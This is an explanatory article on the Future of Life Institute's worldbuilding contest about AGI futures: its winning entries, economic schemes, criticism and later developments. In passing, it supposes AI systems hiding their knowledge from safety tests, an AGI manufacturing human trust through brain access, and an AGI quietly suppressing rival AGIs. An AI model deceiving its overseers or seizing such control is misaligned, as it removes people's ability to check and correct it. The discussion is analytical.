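In "AI for the People", the US and the UK choose lawmakers by lot, a method called sortition that many courts use to select juries. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, team member Chi Rainer Bornfree argued that sortition would bring in people who would never run for office, and that groups with more varied ways of thinking make better decisions. Sortition would also give people something worthwhile to do if AI took their jobs.

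Riesen raised Plato's objection that complicated decisions need experts. Bornfree replied that political questions rarely have one best answer, even if shipbuilding does, and that people learn politics by doing it. Citizens would still hear from experts before voting. AI could help choose what the citizens read, although Bornfree thought it would first have to stop making up facts. Whoever controlled that AI could influence every panel in the country, so its selection of evidence would need as much scrutiny as the lottery.

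The team's other big change is an AI called Lorax that translates what animals communicate. Someone with a brain implant might blink when a dog barks and hear a version in English. Bornfree got the idea from research that used AI to interpret pig calls, and expected the translations to be limited and imperfect. In the story, the translations convince people that humans are not the only intelligent beings that matter. Many become vegetarian, and a campaign wins legal personhood for animals. Bornfree would let animals give evidence to human lawmakers, but was reluctant to make them lawmakers too.

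The implants are also the team's approach to alignment. Bornfree reasoned that an AI living partly in human bodies would want to keep the Earth habitable for them. But the AI's main servers are in orbit, where it could survive without people. Bornfree answered that the AI would enjoy physical sensations, which is a weak guarantee of humanity's survival.

"Computing Counsel" leaves each person in charge of a group of AI advisers. Mark L, one of its authors, told the Future of Life Institute that people in this world are no longer needed for most intellectual work, but that developers build the advisers to depend on a human's wishes. After years of good advice, people who once resented AI for taking their jobs come to see their advisers as persons. Most people socialise with 20 to 100 friends rather than a huge online audience.

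Advice does not protect everyone from their own desires. Some people cannot stop watching AI-generated shows made to suit them perfectly, and doctors treat this "art paralysis" with a drug that resets what they want. A movement of "neo-ascetics" uses the same treatment to remove its members' sex drives. Mark said he could not answer which desires people should want to keep. An adviser that serves a person's wishes needs some answer to that question, especially when it can help change those wishes.

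Rebecca Rapple gave much more power to a single AGI, TAI, which is linked to nearly every human brain. People use it to join a shared ecstatic experience called COMMUNITAS, according to *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI*. Humans do not control TAI, but they trust it because it has declared that it "loves every soul" and seems to improve their lives. Rapple's main assumption was that AI has to help people become better to themselves, their neighbours and the planet. However, an AGI with access to almost everyone's brain might be able to produce that trust even if it didn't deserve it.

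The Millennium Project (2022) presented its fourth-place world in a written story and a video with English and Spanish versions.

### Work, income and ownership

As Riesen remarked in the Future of Life Institute's interview about "To Light", many entries included a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The teams differed over where the money would come from and who would own the machines.

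In "AI for the People", people live partly by selling their data. Anonymous hackers take apart the algorithms of the big social networks and use them to build Our Time, a network that encourages empathy. Its users can sell the data they create, which is valuable to medical researchers as well as advertisers. Bornfree told the Future of Life Institute that data would remain valuable even when AI did many jobs. But this income is not really universal, because people must give up some privacy to get it. Data sales would also need to bring in far more per person than online advertising does now. When Riesen asked how the company behind Our Time would make money, Bornfree did not know.

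The same world uses a currency backed by stored carbon. The team based it on Klima, a real cryptocurrency in which Bornfree and White had invested. They hoped it would raise the price of carbon, so that pollution would cost more and people could profit from keeping carbon out of the atmosphere. This requires someone trustworthy to check that the carbon stays stored.

In "Computing Counsel", companies compete by trying to redistribute their rivals' wealth to their own customers, according to the Future of Life Institute. This could spread wealth while the rivals still had some, but it would do less for people too poor to be attractive customers.

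By 2045 nobody in "Peace Through Prophecy" has to work for a living. Solar, geothermal and fusion power make energy cheap, and there is so much to build that expert construction workers travel by private jet. People with less ambition can earn money from hobbies such as hosting parties or entering sailing competitions. The Delhi Accords put chip factories and supercomputers under government ownership, so governments could use the profits to support everyone. Wagner gave more detail on why there would be plenty to share than on how people would receive it.

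"Core Central" also frees people from necessary work, and many spend their time on education or new hobbies. Team member Henry Shevlin told the Future of Life Institute that capitalism was the least flawed economic system so far, partly because prices carry useful information. A baker can tell from a high price that flour is scarce without knowing why. Shevlin hoped Core Central could do better, but it would need a different way to get this information, which is another reason for it to collect so much data. Burden expected technology companies to object to being unable to build their own AGIs. If the Cores provided everyone's living, people would also need protection against losing it when they disagreed with the system.

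In the Bristol team's world, "Crossing Points", most manual jobs disappear, and only governments and large companies can afford to run AGI. Unless former workers receive benefits or a share in the machines, the money that used to pay their wages will go to the machines' owners. According to the Future of Life Institute, inequality also persists in "Hall of Mirrors", even though most people live better than before. Vassar's team treated this inequality as a flaw, but thought a future could still be good despite it.

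In Rapple's world, people earn TAI's currency, Contribucks, by making positive contributions to society. Contribucks lose value the longer people hold them, which economists call demurrage. This encourages spending, but the rich could still hoard land or houses instead. Contribucks might reward valuable work that now goes unpaid, such as caring for a sick relative. People too sick to contribute might need another income, though, and TAI would have enormous power over everyone's livelihood if it decided what counted as a contribution.

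Mako Yass went furthest towards equality in "To Light", where every human gets an equal share of humanity's future resources, called a cosmic endowment share. He told the Future of Life Institute that nobody yet knows how such a system would work and that people need to figure it out very soon. His rough idea was to reset the distribution of wealth and give everyone the best possible financial advice. He thought this might keep wealth fairly even without further redistribution.

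Good advice would stop some people from wasting their shares or selling them too cheaply. Luck would still matter, and people who wanted to spend now would still end up with less than those who preferred to save. Yass would also have to decide whether children born later got new shares, which would shrink everyone else's, or depended on what their parents had left. A ban on selling shares would keep ownership equal, but it would stop people from trading a claim on the distant future for something they needed today.

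## How judges, press and other readers assessed the entries

The judges put "To Light" first even though Yass had left it unclear how his equal shares would work. Neither the Future of Life Institute's contest page nor CSER's announcement of the Cambridge team's prize explains why any world placed where it did.

FLI described the winners in its 2023 interviews. Guillaume Riesen, the host, praised the imaginative storytelling of "To Light" and its attention to AI safety, and said it goes through one of the most complete transformations in any of the entries. For him, the promise of "Digital Nations" was that learning to live with new kinds of intelligence might produce "wiser and gentler societies". In its notes on "Core Central", FLI praised the world's realistic messiness and attributed it to seven academics having to agree on one future. But FLI wrote these descriptions to introduce guests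 to an audience, more than a year after the prizes, so they are weak evidence of what the judges thought.

Awarding a prize did not mean that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) agreed with a world. When it presented the series, the institute wrote that "FLI is not endorsing any one idea" and that listeners might not choose to live in some of the worlds.

### A magazine article and a rival's reviews

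IEEE Spectrum covered the contest in May 2022, a week after FLI named the finalists and before it announced the winners. The magazine corresponded with two finalists, Rebecca Rapple and the Nairobi team, because their visions were so different. *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI* opened by calling plausibility one of the contest's biggest challenges, but it mostly let the two teams explain their worlds and did not test them. It ended by suggesting that the Nairobi team's humanlike AGIs would "see the problem with turning all humans on earth into paperclips", though an AI could understand why people object to something and still do it.

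Jackson Wagner's reviews, posted on 6 June 2022, were more opinionated. Wagner told readers that he was a contestant and listed his own world among his four favourites. He thought one world, probably "Core Central", read like a UN report or a novel by Kim Stanley Robinson, who writes realistic science fiction about politics and climate. He recommended "To Light" to people who did not want UN reports. He found another world, probably "Hall of Mirrors", strongly pessimistic about people's social motives and leading institutions. He considered that pessimism realistic, and he admired one of the world's stories.

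All four of Wagner's favourites finished in the top three ranks. Someone choosing three rivals at random would have matched this about once in 28 tries, so his taste was evidently close to the judges'. The two opinions were not fully independent, however, because FLI was collecting public comments for the judges at the time, and Wagner's post encouraged people to read these worlds and submit comments.

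### Whether a plausible world could obey the rules

The harshest criticism came before the deadline, in comments on the Future of Life Institute's *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*. One commenter expected superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to follow AGI within a couple of years and transform the world at once. The commenter therefore thought no plausible story could have five years of AGI and still keep the US, the EU and China in balance. The organisers replied that such rapid change was not guaranteed.

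Other readers looked for ways to satisfy the rules. A commenter named Rohin suggested applying the term "AGI" to the AI that exists seven years before the great transformation, so that a story set five years after AGI would take place two years before the transformation. A later reply gave a numerical example, defining slow progress as the economy taking eight years to double before it ever doubles in two. Doubling in eight years requires growth of about 9% a year. If growth reaches that rate halfway through the eight years, and people call the AI of that moment AGI, four years of the slower doubling remain. The faster doubling takes another two, so AGI exists for at least six years before growth speeds up again. Czynski, the most determined critic in the thread, answered that even this much growth would upset world politics.

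A commenter called kokotajlod proposed a different scenario, in which people ask an aligned AGI to take things slowly. The AGI already has every advanced technology but releases it gradually to spare people the shock. It also leaves many decisions to the US, the EU and China because people still want those governments to matter. Czynski argued that somebody else would soon build a less patient AGI. Another reader thought the first AGI could quietly prevent that. If so, the balance of power in FLI's rules would exist largely because the AGI allowed it.

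Czynski also thought the contest was harmful. "Eutopia is Scary", an essay by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, had argued that a truly good future would frighten people today. Czynski concluded that rules which made 2045 look familiar would mislead the public, and perhaps FLI. A defender of the contest replied that 2045 did not have to be the final state of civilisation, and that an unlikely story could still give people something to aim for. The defender's example was the plan to build a private rocket company and use the profits to settle Mars, which had once sounded like science fiction.

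Czynski expected the rules to make every entry look normal. The winning entry counts against that part of the argument, since it has people living indefinitely in huge structures around the sun. A commenter in the thread, very probably Yass, had said they planned to enter and called the five-year rule "kind of trivial" to get past.

### Playing on easy mode

Kokotajlod also worried that entrants would be tempted to set to "easy mode" the things that a good future partly depends on but nobody can change, such as how hard alignment turns out to be and whether dangerous AI gives any warning. This concern applies to the winners whether or not the rules were reasonable. Kokotajlod compared the contest to asking people in January 2020 for hopeful stories about covid-19. They would imagine a less infectious virus and better vaccines, and a government that used their stories as a guide would choose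 bad policies.

An organiser agreed that a good outcome is more interesting when people bring it about than when it happens by luck, and said FLI would consider adjusting the rules to emphasise this. Kokotajlod thought it even more important to warn anyone who planned to learn from the entries.

Wagner returned to the thread as a finalist and admitted that his story made the spread of prediction markets seem "effortless and inevitable", though he considered it a long shot that would take many people's hard work. He hoped the story would inspire some of that work, which he felt partly excused making it look so easy. He was also surprised by how gloomy many entries were. Entrants worried about climate change and giant corporations, but many did not seem to realise that alignment was difficult at all.

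Other winning entries also depended on luck. Yass's entry required researchers to be able to read an AI's knowledge before the AI learned to hide it, and Vassar's required almost everyone to lose interest in building AGI. Wagner's easy setting was different because people could spread prediction markets by working hard, but hard work could not make an AI's knowledge readable if it was unreadable to begin with.

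### Objections to the winning world

One reader of Yass's essay explaining his test thought "To Light" dealt with the wrong problems. The reader called it absurd to give first prize to a world concerned with eternal life when humanity could not support the lifespans it already had, and saw the real problem as an industrial civilisation organised around money and bosses. The reader wanted people to start with small, self-sufficient communities that had renewable energy, direct democracy and a universal income, and expand from there.

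Yass replied that most people should probably keep working on civic and economic reforms of this kind, but he thought it would have been dishonest to depict a future in which those reforms became particularly important to history. People in "To Light" do share wealth equally, but only after AGI has made humanity enormously rich. The judges also gave a prize to Wagner's world, which is based on the opposite view, that political reform decides whether AGI arrives safely.

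After Wagner's review mentioned a fungal organism, Yass commented that Brightmoss does not really come from a fungus, and that only the people who refuse it say it does. This changes little, since the pill works the same way whatever its origin. Yass also admitted that the test cannot show an AI to be safe, which matters much more because the whole alliance in "To Light" starts with that test.

### The timelines against events

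The contest did not ask for predictions, so a wrong guess about 2024 counts against an entry only if its argument depends on that guess.

One event in "Digital Nations" seemed to come true less than a year after FLI announced the winners, when Tuvalu revealed plans to become the first digital nation, as Tonga does in the story. Tuvalu has since made a digital copy of the first land it expects to lose. Riesen called the story "incredibly prescient" in FLI's interview. The team had not known about Tuvalu's plans until FLI told them.

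The resemblance is only partial, because Tuvalu was preparing for a loss that Tonga had already suffered in the story. Some coincidences were also likely, since twenty complete timelines, each with two events a year for 23 years, would contain 920 events.

In the entry by Wagner's team, China encourages local governments to automate their administration in 2024. China announced a national "AI Plus" initiative in March 2024, and in early 2025 several local governments began using language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek for routine work. This is close to what most provinces do in the story. The more important part, in which a few provinces combine AI with prediction markets and the US later goes much further, is still a long shot, as Wagner said it was.

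FLI's rules excluded "major wars or other global catastrophes" before 2045 from the futures entrants could imagine. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, while the contest was open. The word "other" suggests that FLI meant only wars that were catastrophes for the whole world. Even so, entrants were describing two decades of peace between the great powers just as that peace began to look less secure.

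The Nairobi team made a riskier assumption about technology. In its 2045, people still use today's kind of machine learning for optimisation problems, but AGI has come from brain-like computers. So far, ordinary neural networks have kept improving quickly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its mostly software-related tasks. The length was about an hour in March 2025, and by the time of the report public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

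This does not prove that neural networks can have inner lives like those of the team's digital persons. But it matters because safety in the team's world depends on people raising AGIs like children. If ordinary training produces AGI first, people will have to make it safe some other way.

"Hall of Mirrors" has a similar problem. In its future, DeepMind can keep the only AGI in quarantine because hardly anyone will pay for a rival. Anthony Aguirre, who helped introduce the contest, has since written a study about "the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create". In such a race, DeepMind's caution would not stop a competitor from releasing an AGI of its own.

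### What FLI did next

An organiser had told commenters that the contest was "just step 1 in a bigger program" that would try other sets of rules. FLI also considered working with screenwriters and film-makers on fiction based on the winning worlds. It later made the interviews, hoping they would get more people talking about the futures they wanted. On Zencastr, one of several places to hear them, the "Digital Nations" episode had 211 plays after about a year and "To Light" had 78 after about two, though many more people may have listened elsewhere.

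The method has lasted longer than the individual worlds. The Future of Life Institute's *Envisioning positive futures with technology* lists a 2025 course that teaches people to build scenarios for 2035, and a website, Tomorrow's AI, with 13 scenarios that range from good to bad. It is harder to find a policy that came from an entry. FLI still says on its contest page that it hopes the worlds "will inspire real-world initiatives", but gives no example. Tuvalu did not get the idea from the Nairobi team, so it is not an example.

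FLI also returned to warning people about AI. Its contest *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024) offered a grand prize of $20,000 for creative educational material on the risks of superintelligence and drew more than 180 submissions. Signatories of the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence wanted a ban on superintelligent AI until experts agree that it can be developed safely, according to *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), a radio interview by The World with Max Tegmark, the head of FLI. Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) went further, arguing against building AGI as well and for powerful AI tools that people control.

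FLI lists the statement on its contest page among other projects in the same area, without explaining how it relates to the contest. The two are compatible in principle, since the statement would allow superintelligence once experts agreed it was safe, and the governments in both "To Light" and "Peace Through Prophecy" restrict dangerous AI research until they know more about alignment.

Aguirre's later work is harder to reconcile with the winning worlds. According to the subtitle of his study, superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it", whereas people in "Core Central" hand over most of their administration to an AI and live better as a result. His essay also recommends that people look at the risks of AGI and decide not to build it. No entry could describe a world that had made that choice, because the contest required every world to have AGI by 2040.
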